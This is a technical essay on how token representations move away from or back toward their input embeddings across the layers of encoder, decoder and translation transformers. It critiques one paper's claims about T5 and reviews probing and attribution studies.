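Raffel and colleagues scored T5 only on the decoder's output. Singh writes that the encoder's target token is the input itself, and the caption to the Flan-T5 maps repeats this, but it is not true of T5.

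The decoder's output does not indirectly require the encoder to reproduce its input, either. In T5's initial training, the decoder writes the words missing from the encoder's input and does not have to repeat the remaining tokens, except for the placeholders. In the grading task, it has to write only a label.

The premise fits BERT somewhat better, but only at the 1.5% of positions where BERT is trained to predict a token that is left unchanged in its input.

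So if the encoder's vector for "000" stays near its embedding, this cannot be because T5's loss rewards it for predicting "000". At most, it stays there because the loss does not push it towards another token.

### Reaching the next token without context

The decoder's vectors have to move away from their own tokens' input embeddings in T5-small because it uses the same embeddings for input and output. This applies less clearly to Flan-T5, which has separate output embeddings, so a vector can stay close to its input embedding without giving the current token a high score as a prediction.

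The weakest premise is the one that only information from other positions can move a vector to the next token. A feed-forward layer, which works on one position at a time, can do it alone. Let the embedding of "Barack" be (1, 0) and that of "Obama" (0, 1). One neuron in the layer reads the first number, so its value is 1 for "Barack" and 0 for "Obama". When active, it adds (−1, 1). The result for "Barack" is

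(1, 0) + (−1, 1) = (0, 1)

which is exactly the embedding of "Obama". With one neuron for each vocabulary entry, a large enough layer could send every token to its most common successor. This would be a bigram model, which predicts the next token purely from how often pairs of tokens occur together. Its predictions would often be poor, but every vector would have left its own token without reading any other.

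In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) found something similar in trained models. They froze the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models, both decoder-only, and searched for a small set of weights that would imitate bigram predictions with the others set to zero. They kept the input and output embeddings and the normalisation weights. About 10 million weights were enough for the best match, regardless of the model's size. In Pythia 1B, the token-level losses from a set with 0.17% of the non-embedding weights correlated at 0.959 with those of a true bigram model.

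The first feed-forward layer contained more of these weights than any other part of the model. In the fully trained Pythia 1B, 82.1% were in feed-forward layers and 17.9% in attention. Because the subnetwork includes attention weights, it is not a pure example of the "Barack" calculation, but the predictions it imitates depend only on the current token.

Chang and Bergen then measured movement by fitting two linear maps for each layer, one from its vectors back to the input embeddings and one from its vectors to the final vectors. They took the median angle by which each map rotates. A smaller angle means that the layer's vectors need less rotation to reach that map's target.

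| Change in the first layer | Angle to input embeddings | Angle to final vectors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, full model | 0° to 56.2° | 70.5° to 46.3° |
| Pythia 160M, bigram subnetwork only | 0° to 47.0° | 68.5° to 34.5° |

The bigram subnetwork of Pythia 160M, which contains 8.5% of the model's non-embedding weights, produced the turn without the rest of the model. A random set of weights with the same size and distribution over layers produced a much weaker turn. Removing the bigram subnetwork from a full model made its predictions much worse, while removing a random set of the same size had little effect.

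Losses in the full Pythia 1B correlate with those of a bigram model at only 0.632, because the full model also uses earlier tokens. It needs information from other positions to predict the next token well, but not to move a vector away from the current token. The same could be true of Singh's decoder vector. The grading model's output always begins with one of two labels, so its feed-forward layers could move the padding token's vector towards both before cross-attention determines which is correct.

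### What the head counts imply

Singh reports that about 80% of the heads in T5's encoder suppress the current token, although the encoder's vectors supposedly stay near their input tokens. If vectors moved away from their tokens by attending elsewhere, this negative self-bias should be more common in the decoder, whose vectors do move away. The decoder's figure is about 30%, but it counts heads that amplify distant positions.

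The two percentages measure different things, so they do not prove that the encoder attends less to the current token than the decoder does. A head can favour both distant positions and its own, as the one with a self-bias of +2.12 does. The decoder also has cross-attention, which never reads the current token's position, but the counts don't support the claim that the decoder directs much more attention to other positions than the encoder does. Testing that claim would require the average attention to the current token in each layer of both stacks and the size of what attention adds, and Singh shows only individual heads.

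The residual path suggests another explanation for the 80%. A token's vector is already in the sum, so a head can add more by attending to other tokens than by copying that vector again. Negative self-bias would then help add context to an encoder vector while the vector stays near its token. This explanation also accounts for the bias in encoders that don't predict a next token, though no one appears to have tested it on T5.

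### The gap in GPT-style models

Singh acknowledges that the argument is hard to apply to decoder-only models. They have no cross-attention, so by this argument they depend on negative self-bias in self-attention. But GPT models add position information only once, at the input, and Singh expects it to fade quickly after the first layer. Singh calls it "a mystery" how such models could produce negative self-bias.

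Singh offers two tentative answers. The first is that random sampling makes repetition less of a problem than always choosing the top token does. But sampling happens after the model computes the final vector, so it cannot explain how that vector moved. The second is an interplay between the arrangement of the embeddings and what Singh calls filters, which are operations on a single position, such as feed-forward layers. This answer is more promising, but it also exposes an inconsistency in the paper. Singh says elsewhere that filters can rotate a vector, and a rotated vector can end up near a different token without any context.

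In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) describe feed-forward neurons that fit this role. They studied OPT, a family of decoder-only models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and looked for neurons that respond to one token or a few variants of it, whatever tokens come before it. The largest model has 5,351 of these neurons. To see what such a neuron does, they compared the vector it adds with the tokens of the vocabulary.

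One neuron in the 66-billion-parameter OPT model responds to "weather" and its variants. The vector it adds raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" and lowers the score of "weather", much as the neuron in the "Barack" example adds (−1, 1). More than 80% of the token-detecting neurons add a vector that points away from the tokens that trigger them. OPT, like GPT, adds position information at the input, so this mechanism does not depend on T5's position biases.

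This answer is possible but still incomplete. The detectors in the largest model cover just over 10,000 tokens, and Voita and colleagues inferred the detectors' effect from the weights. They did not switch the neurons off to test whether the vectors then stayed near their own tokens.

### A stronger version of the argument

The argument is stronger if it starts from the residual path and drops the claims about attention. It then depends on whether removing or outweighing the input embedding lowers the training loss.

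In a decoder with tied embeddings, the token vector moves away from its input embedding because tying creates a bias towards repeating the current token. If the input embedding e remains whole in the residual sum, it adds e · e to the current token's score, so training will usually favour any change that lowers this score relative to the next token's. Feed-forward layers, self-attention and cross-attention can all make such a change.

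The layers do not have to remove the embedding. Suppose the embeddings of the current and next tokens have equal length and are at right angles, and the final vector is

h = e_current + c · e_next

The next token scores higher than the current one when c is above 1. At c = 3, the cosine is 0.95 to the next token and 0.32 to the current one.

No output score penalises T5's encoder vectors for retaining part of the current token's embedding. This removes one pressure that would move them away from their embeddings, but they could still move. Cross-attention multiplies the encoder's output by learned key and value matrices, which could undo a rotation applied to all the encoder's vectors at once. T5 could therefore, in principle, work just as well with encoder vectors that point in very different directions from their embeddings. Residual connections make such a rotation less likely, and the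 decoder may need information about which words were in the input, but how close the vectors stay has to be measured.

This version predicts that a decoder's vectors will leave their own tokens even without negative self-bias, as happens in GPT-2, and that changing the training objective without changing the architecture will change where the vectors go. T5 alone cannot test the second prediction, because its encoder and decoder differ in their attention masks and cross-attention as well as in their targets.

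## One architecture trained on three objectives

If the training objective determines how token vectors move, changing the objective should change their movement even when the architecture stays the same. In 2019, Voita and colleagues trained transformers to translate, to predict the next token and to restore masked tokens. They measured how much information each layer's vectors contain about their input tokens. Across layers, the next-token model steadily lost this information, the translation encoder kept most of it, and the masked-token model lost some and then regained it.

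### Three models from the same starting point

All three models were the size of the original base transformer, with six layers and 512 numbers per token vector. They started from the same random weights and shared a vocabulary of about 32,000 English tokens. The main experiments used 5.8 million English-German sentence pairs. The translation model trained on both languages, and the other two trained only on the English half. Voita and colleagues compared these two with the translation model's encoder, which also reads English.

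The same patterns appeared in repeat experiments with other random starting weights and with English-French data, using between 2.5 million and 38 million sentence pairs.

### How much a vector reveals about its token

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a token T and its vector Z at some layer,

I(T; Z) = H(T) − H(T|Z)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the token, in bits, and H(T|Z) is the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. Suppose the token is "is", "are", "was" or "were", all equally likely, so that H(T) is 2 bits. If the vector always reveals the word, the mutual information is 2 bits. If it reveals only the tense, two words remain possible and the mutual information is 1 bit. If all four words remain equally likely, the mutual information is 0.

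It is hard to calculate how much a vector of 512 continuous numbers reveals about its token, because almost no two vectors are identical. Voita and colleagues therefore collected vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted each layer's vectors into 10,000 clusters of similar vectors, and calculated how much the cluster reveals about the token. A cluster that contains only "is" leaves no uncertainty about the token, while one that mixes four words equally leaves 2 bits.

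They checked the results with a nearest-neighbour test on 100 randomly chosen words. For each word, they mixed the vectors of 1,000 occurrences with those of 9,000 occurrences of the ten words with the closest embeddings. They then counted how often a vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. A layer that no longer distinguished these words at all would score about 10%.

Neither test compares a vector with its input embedding. Like Singh's similarity maps, both would give the same result if a layer applied the same rotation to all its vectors. A large loss of token identity suggests drift, because vectors close to their own embeddings would be easy to tell apart. But a vector can keep its token identity and still be far from its embedding.

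### Three different curves

In the next-token model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer. It also fell in the translation encoder, but much less. In the masked model, it fell at first and then rose again in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues gave the masked model sentences without placeholders for this test, so the input token at each position was also the correct prediction. The nearest-neighbour test produced very similar curves.

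The translation result agrees with what Singh saw in T5's encoder, but it does not support Singh's premise that the encoder's target is its own input. Voita (2019) gives a simpler reason in *Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, a blog post about the experiment. Nothing forces the encoder to discard information about the token, and that information may be useful for translation.

Voita and colleagues also measured information about the token each model has to predict. In the next-token model, information about the next token rose as information about the current one fell. For the masked model, they used only positions where they had replaced the original token with a random one. If "seven" replaces "good" in "That is good.", for example, the vector starts as a vector for "seven", but the model has to use it to predict "good". Information about the random token fell with depth,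 while information about the original rose.

### Compression and prediction

Voita and colleagues explain these curves with the information bottleneck, a theory that Tishby and others introduced in 1999. According to this theory, a good representation Z of an input X keeps what helps to predict an output Y and discards the rest. It maximises

I(Z; Y) − λ I(Z; X)

where λ sets the penalty for keeping information about the input. Tishby and Zaslavsky later applied the idea to the successive layers of a neural network.

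A token's vector helps predict the output at its own position and supplies information to other positions. In the top layer, it has only one of these uses. The next-token model's final vectors are used only for prediction, because no later attention step reads them, while the translation encoder's final vectors are used only to inform the decoder. This explains why the next-token model can lose information about the current token without harm and the translation encoder cannot.

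The curves don't establish that training actively compresses the vectors, because the training loss has no penalty for keeping information about the input. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) recounts later studies of simple networks, which found that compression can depend on the activation function and that networks can generalise without it. The curves can also be explained without compression. As the layers add information about the prediction, that information can dominate the distances between vectors, so the clusters reflect the current token less and less.

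### How the masked model regains the token

Each layer computes its vectors only from those of the layer below, so a layer as a whole can't contain more information about the input than the one before it. But a single token vector can gain information from other positions. Voita and colleagues therefore suggest that the masked model gets the extra information about the token from the surrounding tokens. For example, a lower layer could copy information about "good" to the position of "is", and a higher layer could copy it back. The context could also make "good" easier to guess.

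This reasoning holds for exact mutual information, but the cluster estimate can rise even when no information moves between positions. Suppose a vector's first number is 1 for "is" and −1 for "was", while its second ranges from −100 to 100 depending on the context. A small number of clusters would group the vectors by context rather than by word, so the estimate would be low even though the first number identifies the word. If a feed-forward layer then multiplied the first number by 1,000, the clusters would separate the words and the estimate would rise. Some of the information that the masked model seems to regain may therefore never have left the vector.

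Evidence from BERT makes this plausible. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, trained a separate map for each layer to turn token vectors back into the vectors that entered the first layer. They checked whether each result was closer to the correct input vector than to any other in the same text. Tokens remained largely identifiable, though gradually less so towards the later layers. But this test was easier than the one with 9,000 occurrences of similar words, because the texts had only 58 tokens on average. BERT's input vectors also include position, so a map could find the right one from its position alone.

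Whatever the source of the information, the recovery shows that later layers can bring a vector back towards its token. The masked model's training encourages this return. The procedure leaves as many selected tokens unchanged as it replaces with random ones, so when a position counts towards the loss and shows an ordinary token rather than a mask, that token is the correct answer about half the time. Checking the token against its context therefore helps the model make the right prediction.

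How close the vector comes to its input embedding as it regains the token's identity depends on weight tying. A tied model uses the same embeddings for input and output, so the vector has to move back towards its input embedding. Without tying, it can approach a separate output embedding instead.

### Context, rare words and change per layer

The nearest-neighbour method also works for other properties, such as the identity of adjacent tokens. In the next-token model, information about the previous token faded as information about the next one formed. In the masked model, adjacent tokens became more important up to the second layer and less important after that. Voita and colleagues interpret this as the model first gathering context, then reconstructing the token. The translation encoder preserved a token's position in the sentence best.

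To measure how much each layer changes the vectors, they used canonical correlation analysis, which compares two sets of vectors for the same tokens, such as those from layers 2 and 3. It finds a weighted sum of the numbers in one set that correlates as strongly as possible with a weighted sum of the numbers in the other, then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The version they used, PWCCA, averages these correlations, giving more weight to directions that account for more of the vectors. An average of 1 means that one set is a linear transformation of the other, and 0 means that they are uncorrelated. Subtracting the average from 1 gives a distance. A layer that only rotated its vectors would have a distance of 0, so this measure also differs from drift.

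In the translation encoder, each layer changed the vectors less than the one before. The other two models showed no such steady decline, which fits the idea that they first gather context and then form a prediction.

The vectors of frequent words changed more than those of rare words in every layer of the translation encoder. They also changed more in the next-token model, although the difference shrank towards the top layers. In the masked model, rebuilding the token seemed to require larger changes for rare words than for frequent ones.

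Rare words generally had more influence on other tokens than frequent words did. Voita and colleagues measured a word's influence by preventing the other positions from attending to it in one layer and comparing how much their vectors changed. The influence of rare words was extreme in the first layer of the translation encoder and in every layer of the next-token model, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. They suspected that masking and random replacement teach a model not to rely too much on any one token. To test this, they retrained the translation and next-token models with 10% of the input tokens replaced at random, and the extreme influence disappeared. At least one difference between the models therefore came from the altered input rather than from the token they had to predict.

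### What the experiment isolates

Architecture, data and starting weights were the same, but the models differed in more than their targets.

| | Translation encoder | Next-token model | Masked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Two-way | Left-to-right | Two-way |
| Input tokens replaced in training | None | None | 13.5% |
| Positions with a target token | None | All | 15% |
| Length of training | Until convergence | Until convergence | 1 million steps |

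The translation encoder and the masked model make the cleanest comparison because both use two-way attention. Only the masked model recovers the token's identity, so the attention mask cannot explain this difference. The probable cause is that the masked model is trained to predict the token at its own position, although the altered input and the length of training could also contribute.

Why the next-token model loses so much more information about the input token than the translation encoder is harder to explain, because the two differ in both target and mask. PWCCA distances don't resolve this. They were much larger between models with different objectives than between models with different random starts, and the next-token model differed most from the other two. Voita and colleagues offer two reasons, which their data cannot separate. The other two models have access to the whole sentence,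 and both are trained to translate or reconstruct the current token.

The rise in information about the next token is easier to attribute to the objective, because the loss directly measures how well the model predicts that token. A left-to-right mask would not by itself cause a vector to represent a token that the mask hides.

Voita and colleagues did not track the translation model's decoder, where cross-attention might change how much of the current token the vectors keep. Their results therefore support Singh's observation about the encoder, but their only evidence about the decoder is indirect and comes from a decoder-only model.

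Comparing the vectors of an ordinary decoder with those of a next-token model that uses two-way attention would test the effect of the mask while keeping the training target the same. *ENTP* (2024) describes how to build such a model. The model reads the text only up to the current token, lets all the tokens in that stretch attend to each other, and recomputes their vectors for every new prediction. No one appears to have made this comparison for token identity. Changing the mask of an already trained model would not be an equivalent test, because its weights were learned with the original mask.

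### Evidence from larger models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the full three-way comparison on larger models. The closest newer work is on masked diffusion models, which are trained to restore masked tokens and which generate text by filling in masked positions over several steps.

*On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to LLaDA-8B, a 32-layer model of this kind, to check whether each layer's top prediction matched the token in the final text. Early layers did poorly and late layers did much better, even at positions where the token was already visible. This resembles the recovery in the 2019 masked model, but it doesn't show that the early layers had lost the token, because they may have held it in coordinates that the output matrix does not decode. The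 test used only ten maths problems.

Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, compared LLaDA with Qwen2.5-7B, a next-token model. In layers 1 to 13 of LLaDA, the cosine between a token's vectors in adjacent layers was above 0.95, and the largest changes came in layers 24 to 31. Qwen2.5 had no similarly stable range of layers. Small changes can still add up, since a cosine of 0.95 is an angle of about 18 degrees, and five turns of that size in the same direction make about a right angle. Zhong and colleagues found a much larger change between LLaDA's embeddings and its first layer, so its token vectors may move away from their embeddings early and then change slowly.

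Goel and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective, but the two models also differ in attention mask and training data. Their third model, Dream-7B, started from Qwen2.5's weights and was then trained on masked diffusion with bidirectional attention. Its vectors still changed from layer to layer much as Qwen2.5's do, which Goel and colleagues attribute to the starting weights. Another possible reason is that Dream still predicts the token one position ahead, as *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) notes. If so, the vector at each position still has the next token as its target, and the training target could also explain the resemblance to Qwen2.5.

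Larger models may not show the smooth curves of a six-layer model. *Steering Without Breaking* finds that small diffusion models form their predictions gradually, whereas in LLaDA and Dream the predictions appear abruptly at certain layers. *A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025) reports a late shift in two next-token models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B. The cosine between adjacent layers was at or near 1 for much of the stack and fell to about 0.7 at the end. These are raw cosines, so a few dominant dimensions could hide changes in the middle layers.

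Conklin and colleagues tested the compression account over training instead of from layer to layer. In OLMo 2 7B, information about the output rose first, and then information about the input fell. The 32-billion-parameter version followed a similar course, but the 1-billion-parameter version did not compress much. These results support the account for large next-token models. They don't show at which layers the models lose information about the current token, because Conklin and colleagues average over all layers. Comparing objectives would also require other kinds of model.

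In *How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation*, Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues (2025) found that two-way models such as RoBERTa keep more information about the input than left-to-right models such as MobileLLM. But they measured information about the whole input, and the models differ in training data and objective as well as in attention.

Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, came closer to a controlled test. They continued training a 22-layer French encoder on 10 billion tokens of biomedical text, using either next-token prediction or masked language modelling, and then gave both versions a shorter period of masked training. In layers 0 to 7, the two versions differed 5 to 44 times as much as two masked models with different random seeds, while in higher layers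 the ratio was close to 1. The objective can therefore change the lower layers in ways that persist after the model returns to masked training. However, they changed the attention mask together with the objective, and they did not measure token identity.

Voita and colleagues suggested in 2019 that masked training produces better general-purpose vectors because a next-token model discards information about the current token and has no access to later ones. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) reports that next-token training followed by masked training works better than masked training alone. Next-token training is therefore a useful first stage for an encoder, even if the vectors lose information about the current token during that stage. The hypothesis could still hold for the finished vectors, since the two-stage training also ends with masked training.

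*Seq vs Seq* (2025) presents Ettin, a set of paired encoders and decoders with 17 million to 1 billion parameters that is suitable for repeating the 2019 tests. Ettin also includes encoders that began as decoders, and decoders that began as encoders. Measuring token identity in each layer of these models would show whether its fall and recovery persist at a larger scale, and how much of the pattern remains after a change of objective.

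## How encoder and decoder share the work in translation and question answering

In 2019, Voita and colleagues studied the encoder of a translation model but not its decoder. In *Probing Word Translations in the Transformer and Trading Decoder for Encoder Layers* (2020), Xu, van Genabith and colleagues measured how often the correct word of the translation could be read from the token vectors at each layer of one model's encoder and decoder. Many words could be read from the encoder, even from its input embeddings, but surprisingly few could be read from the decoder's lower layers.

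### The word-translation probe

Xu and colleagues trained a transformer with six layers per stack to translate English into German, then froze it. All its embeddings were tied. For each layer, they trained a probe, a 512-by-512 matrix that converts the layer's vectors into a form that the frozen output embeddings can score, much like a trained lens. A layer's accuracy is the share of German tokens that its probe predicts correctly.

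In the decoder, the probe's target at each position is the next German token, as in training. The encoder's vectors are at English positions, and the two sentences may differ in length and word order, so probing the encoder also requires knowing which English words correspond to each German word.

The decoder's cross-attention supplies this alignment. Six layers with eight heads each produce 48 tables of attention weights, A₁ to A₄₈, which show how strongly each German position draws on each English one. The probe learns a weight p for each table and combines them:

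A = p₁A₁ + p₂A₂ + … + p₄₈A₄₈

T = AᵀE

E contains the encoder's vectors and T contains one combined vector for each German token. For example, if the weights for "gut" are 0.9 on "good" and 0.1 on "is", its combined vector is 0.9 times the vector for "good" plus 0.1 times the vector for "is". The probe has to predict "gut" from this vector.

Xu and colleagues also tested what each attention step contributes by skipping it in the layer under examination. The table gives accuracies in percent.

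| Layer | Encoder | Decoder | Decoder without this layer's self-attention | Decoder without this layer's cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 40.73 | 13.72 | – | – |
| 1 | 41.85 | 20.52 | 17.46 | 16.47 |
| 2 | 43.75 | 26.06 | 21.03 | 22.91 |
| 3 | 45.49 | 34.13 | 26.68 | 27.79 |
| 4 | 47.14 | 55.00 | 39.43 | 35.32 |
| 5 | 48.35 | 66.14 | 62.60 | 55.84 |
| 6 | 49.22 | 70.80 | 70.13 | 69.03 |

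The encoder's accuracy improves a little at every layer. The decoder's accuracy starts much lower, then jumps by 20.87 points at layer 4 and overtakes the encoder's.

English and German share some word pieces, which might make the encoder's task too easy. About 14% of the English pieces in the training data also appear in the German translation of their sentence. But a Czech-English model gave similar results. The percentage rose from 41.87% to 49.39% in its encoder and from 16.26% to 67.10% in its decoder, again with the largest jump at layer 4.

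### How an encoder vector can stay put and still translate

An accuracy of 40.73% at the embeddings is high for vectors that contain no context, but some of it comes from the probing method. When Xu and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a random one but kept the trained model's alignment, the probe still reached 23.66%, both at the embeddings and at layer 6. Random vectors still differ from word to word, so training a matrix on them can recover some translations. The trained embeddings add about 17 points to this baseline, and the six layers together add another 8.5.

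An encoder vector can pass the probe's test without moving towards the German word. Suppose the embedding of "good" is (1, 0) and that of "gut" is (0, 1). A matrix that swaps the two numbers turns one into the other, so a vector that stayed at "good" would still pass. Cross-attention can make a similar conversion with its value matrix. High translation accuracy is therefore compatible with Singh's observation that a T5 encoder vector stayed near its input token, and with the translation encoder's strong retention of token identity.

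However, the alignment helps the encoder somewhat. The decoder computes the cross-attention weights after reading the correct German words so far, and these weights determine which English word the probe translates next. Choosing that word is part of translating, so the decoder contributes to the translation even though none of its vectors enter the probe. Xu and colleagues argue that, because the probe receives no decoder vectors, the alignment only carries the correct answers over to the encoder's side.

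They also tried translating without the decoder's layers by applying the trained matrix and the output embeddings directly to each encoder vector. The resulting words stay in English order. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the words and word sequences it shares with a human translation, and BLEU-1 counts only single words.

| Vectors used | BLEU-1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder embeddings | 33.1 | 7.92 |
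| Encoder layer 6 | 48.6 | 13.45 |
| Full model | 62.0 | 33.26 |

The encoder's output thus yields many of the right words but not a proper German sentence.

Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, repeated the probe and then removed the alignment. Without the alignment, BLEU-1 on transcripts of TED talks was 15.9 at the embeddings, 32.5 after one encoder layer and 40.5 after six. With it, accuracy on the same talks rose only from 39.0% to 43.4%. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the first encoder layer seems to matter much more when the decoder does not select the words.

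### The decoder's late switch

At the decoder's embedding layer, the probe has only the current German token and its position, so it can learn little more than which token tends to follow which, and it scores 13.72%. The encoder's probe starts from the English word that corresponds to the answer, which is a much better clue. The probe measures how well a layer's vectors predict the next word, and a layer may do useful work that only later layers turn into a prediction. The low scores of decoder layers 1 to 3 therefore don't show that these layers do little, although Xu and colleagues suggest that the decoder has some "lazy" layers.

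In the first three layers, skipping self-attention has a similar effect to skipping cross-attention. From layer 4 on, skipping cross-attention causes a larger drop, which at layer 4 is 19.68 points, compared with 15.57 for self-attention. Skipping either one at layer 6 lowers the result by less than 2 points, because the prediction is almost complete by then. Some of these drops may come from disruption, since the layer's feed-forward network receives an input unlike any it received in training.

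Yan and colleagues describe a stricter test of the decoder, the ordinary logit lens, which multiplies each layer's vectors directly by the model's output matrix. In a similar English-German model, accuracy was 0.0% at layer 1, 3.4% at layer 2, 13.1% at layer 3, 32.6% at layer 4, 58.3% at layer 5 and 69.4% at layer 6. With a trained matrix, Xu and colleagues had reached 20.52% at layer 1, so information about the next word seems to be present before the vector points towards that word's output embedding.

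A score of 0.0% is worse than always guessing a common word, perhaps because the vector is still close to its own token. Yan and colleagues followed the settings of Vaswani and colleagues, whose model has tied embeddings, so such a vector would predict its own token again, which is rarely correct. Yan and colleagues don't report which tokens ranked first at layer 1, so this is a guess, but it fits a decoder vector that starts at the current token and moves away from it in the middle layers.

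### What the decoder takes from the source

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sub-layer Functionalities of Transformer Decoder*, studied six-layer decoders that translate English into German, Chinese and French. They took vectors from three points in each layer: after self-attention, from the output of cross-attention before the model adds it to the residual path, and at the end of the layer. They trained a one-layer decoder to reconstruct either the source sentence or the translation from these vectors. A better reconstruction means the vectors contain more information about that sentence.

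Information about the translation increased through all the layers, while information about the source increased in the lower layers and fell near the top. Source information in the output of cross-attention rose and fell in the same way, but slightly earlier than in the layer's final vectors, which suggests that cross-attention drives the changes in those vectors.

To find out why the source information falls, Yang and colleagues took the source word with the most cross-attention at each position and compared these choices with human alignments. In the lower layers, the choices matched poorly but together soon covered much of the source sentence. Higher layers aligned words much better, with the lowest error at layer 5. The change came at layer 4 for German and layer 3 for Chinese.

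The lower decoder layers therefore seem to gather a broad view of the source, while later ones pick out the word to translate next. This would explain why Xu and colleagues found low accuracy in the first three layers and a jump at the fourth. It would also explain how a vector can lose source information while the prediction improves, since the rest of the English sentence is no longer needed once the vector is about to produce "gut".

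Cross-attention needs information about what the decoder has already written in order to find the right source word. When Yang and colleagues trained an English-German model without self-attention in the decoder, the alignment error rose from 0.37 to 0.54 and BLEU fell from 27.45 to 22.76. Swapping the order of self-attention and cross-attention did no harm.

Removing the feed-forward network from every decoder layer and retraining the models lowered BLEU by only 0.16 for German and 0.32 for French, and raised it by 0.91 for Chinese. The bigram subnetworks in GPT-2 and Pythia suggest that feed-forward layers can move a vector from the current token towards the next one without context. But a translation decoder can evidently move vectors towards the next token without feed-forward layers.

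### Source and prefix

Each prediction draws on the source sentence and on the prefix, the part of the translation already written. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, divided the credit between them with layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts from the score of the predicted token and works backwards, dividing the credit for each number among the numbers that produced it. If a value of 4 is the sum of 3 and 1, the first receives three quarters of the credit and the second one quarter. At every cross-attention step, some credit passes to the encoder. In the end, all of it lies on source and prefix tokens:

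R(source) + R(prefix) = 1

In an English-French model, the source's share fell as the translation grew longer, and it dropped sharply for the token that ends the sentence. Models trained on more data relied more on the source. When the researchers replaced the prefix with text from an unrelated sentence, the source's share fell at every position, even after a single wrong token. The researchers counted only positive contributions, which limits the method's use for measuring drift because it doesn't count the contribution of a step that helps by subtracting the current token's embedding.

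Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) used a different method in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*. They wrote the output of each attention step as a sum with one part per input token and gave more credit to the parts closest to the total. They then multiplied these contributions through the layers. The input token at the same position accounted for 41% of the contributions to an encoder's final vector in a six-layer German-English model, and just over 47% in a 12-layer multilingual model. This supports the finding that translation encoders retain their tokens, but these percentages, unlike cosines, don't measure how close the final vector is to its input embedding.

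Raw cross-attention weights are a poor guide to what the decoder uses. They often fall on the marker that ends the source sentence, whose value vector is almost zero, so cross-attention then adds very little. A decoder position can use the marker this way to skip reading the source. Ferrando and colleagues found that the more attention the marker receives, the more of the result comes from the residual path. Their corrected measure of each source token's contribution also matched human word alignments better than the raw weights did, with an error of 38.8% instead of 47.7%. The probe of Xu and colleagues may underestimate what the encoder's vectors contain because it relies on raw weights, although it can favour the heads that align best.

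The two attribution methods give different results for this marker. Voita and colleagues found that it influences the translation more than any other source token. But they measured its influence through the whole model, where other encoder positions can absorb information from it before the decoder reads them.

Both methods link low use of the source to hallucinations, which are fluent translations that have little to do with the source sentence. Yan and colleagues used the word-translation probe to look for where hallucinations originate. They identified 652 hallucinations among 7,883 sentences from TED talks. Accuracy on these was 28.6% at the encoder's embeddings, compared with 39.0% on the full set, and the later encoder layers widened this gap only slightly. At the decoder's last layer, accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 68.0% on the full set. But they identified hallucinations by very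 low overlap with the human translation, which also selects sentences that people translated freely. A word-by-word probe would do badly on such sentences even if the model's embeddings were sound.

### Moving layers from decoder to encoder

If much of the translation can be read from the encoder, a model might work with fewer decoder layers. This would save time, because the encoder processes the whole sentence at once, while the decoder runs once for every token it generates. Xu and colleagues trained English-German models with layers divided differently between the encoder and decoder, and timed them on a test set of 3,003 sentences.

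| Encoder layers | Decoder layers | BLEU | Decoding time | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 27.96 | 44 s | 1.00× |
| 8 | 4 | 28.61 | 31 s | 1.42× |
| 10 | 2 | 28.47 | 19 s | 2.32× |
| 11 | 1 | 27.02 | 13 s | 3.38× |
| 18 | 4 | 29.38 | 32 s | 1.38× |

Moving four layers from the decoder to the encoder made the model more than twice as fast and slightly improved the translations. Only the model with a single decoder layer did worse than the original. In *Deep Encoder, Shallow Decoder*, Kasai, Pappas and colleagues (2020) independently found that one decoder layer can work well if the encoder is deep enough. Their single-layer decoder translated much better than systems that write all the words of a translation in parallel, at a similar speed.

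In the model with two decoder layers, the probe's accuracy rose from 14.04% at the embeddings to 37.42% after the first layer and 68.77% after the second. The same change took six layers in the original model, so a decoder vector does not need a fixed number of layers to move from the current token to the next. Skipping cross-attention in the second layer caused a drop of 28.10 points, more than skipping it in any layer of the six-layer decoder.

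The advantage of a shallow decoder may not hold in every design. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) uses a large language model as part of a translation encoder and varies the number of layers stacked on top of it. Extra decoder layers helped more than extra encoder layers, which helped a little. But going from 8 to 16 decoder layers reduced decoding speed by 39%.

### Reading the encoder through the decoder

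The logit lens cannot show an encoder's intermediate predictions as it does a decoder's. A decoder's middle layers lie on the residual path to the final prediction, so scoring their vectors against the vocabulary often makes sense. The encoder's residual path ends at its top layer. From there, information reaches the decoder only through cross-attention, which adds it to the vector of a different token.

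One can still score encoder vectors against the output embeddings. In a model with tied embeddings, the scores show which token's embedding an encoder vector is close to, but not how the decoder would use that vector.

Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, therefore used the whole decoder as the lens. Normally, the decoder reads the encoder's top layer n, after a final normalisation f. DecoderLens stops the encoder at an earlier layer i and lets the decoder write its answer from there:

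normal output = Dec(f(Enc(text)ₙ))

DecoderLens output = Dec(f(Enc(text)ᵢ))

It requires no extra training, and the result is a piece of text instead of a ranking of tokens.

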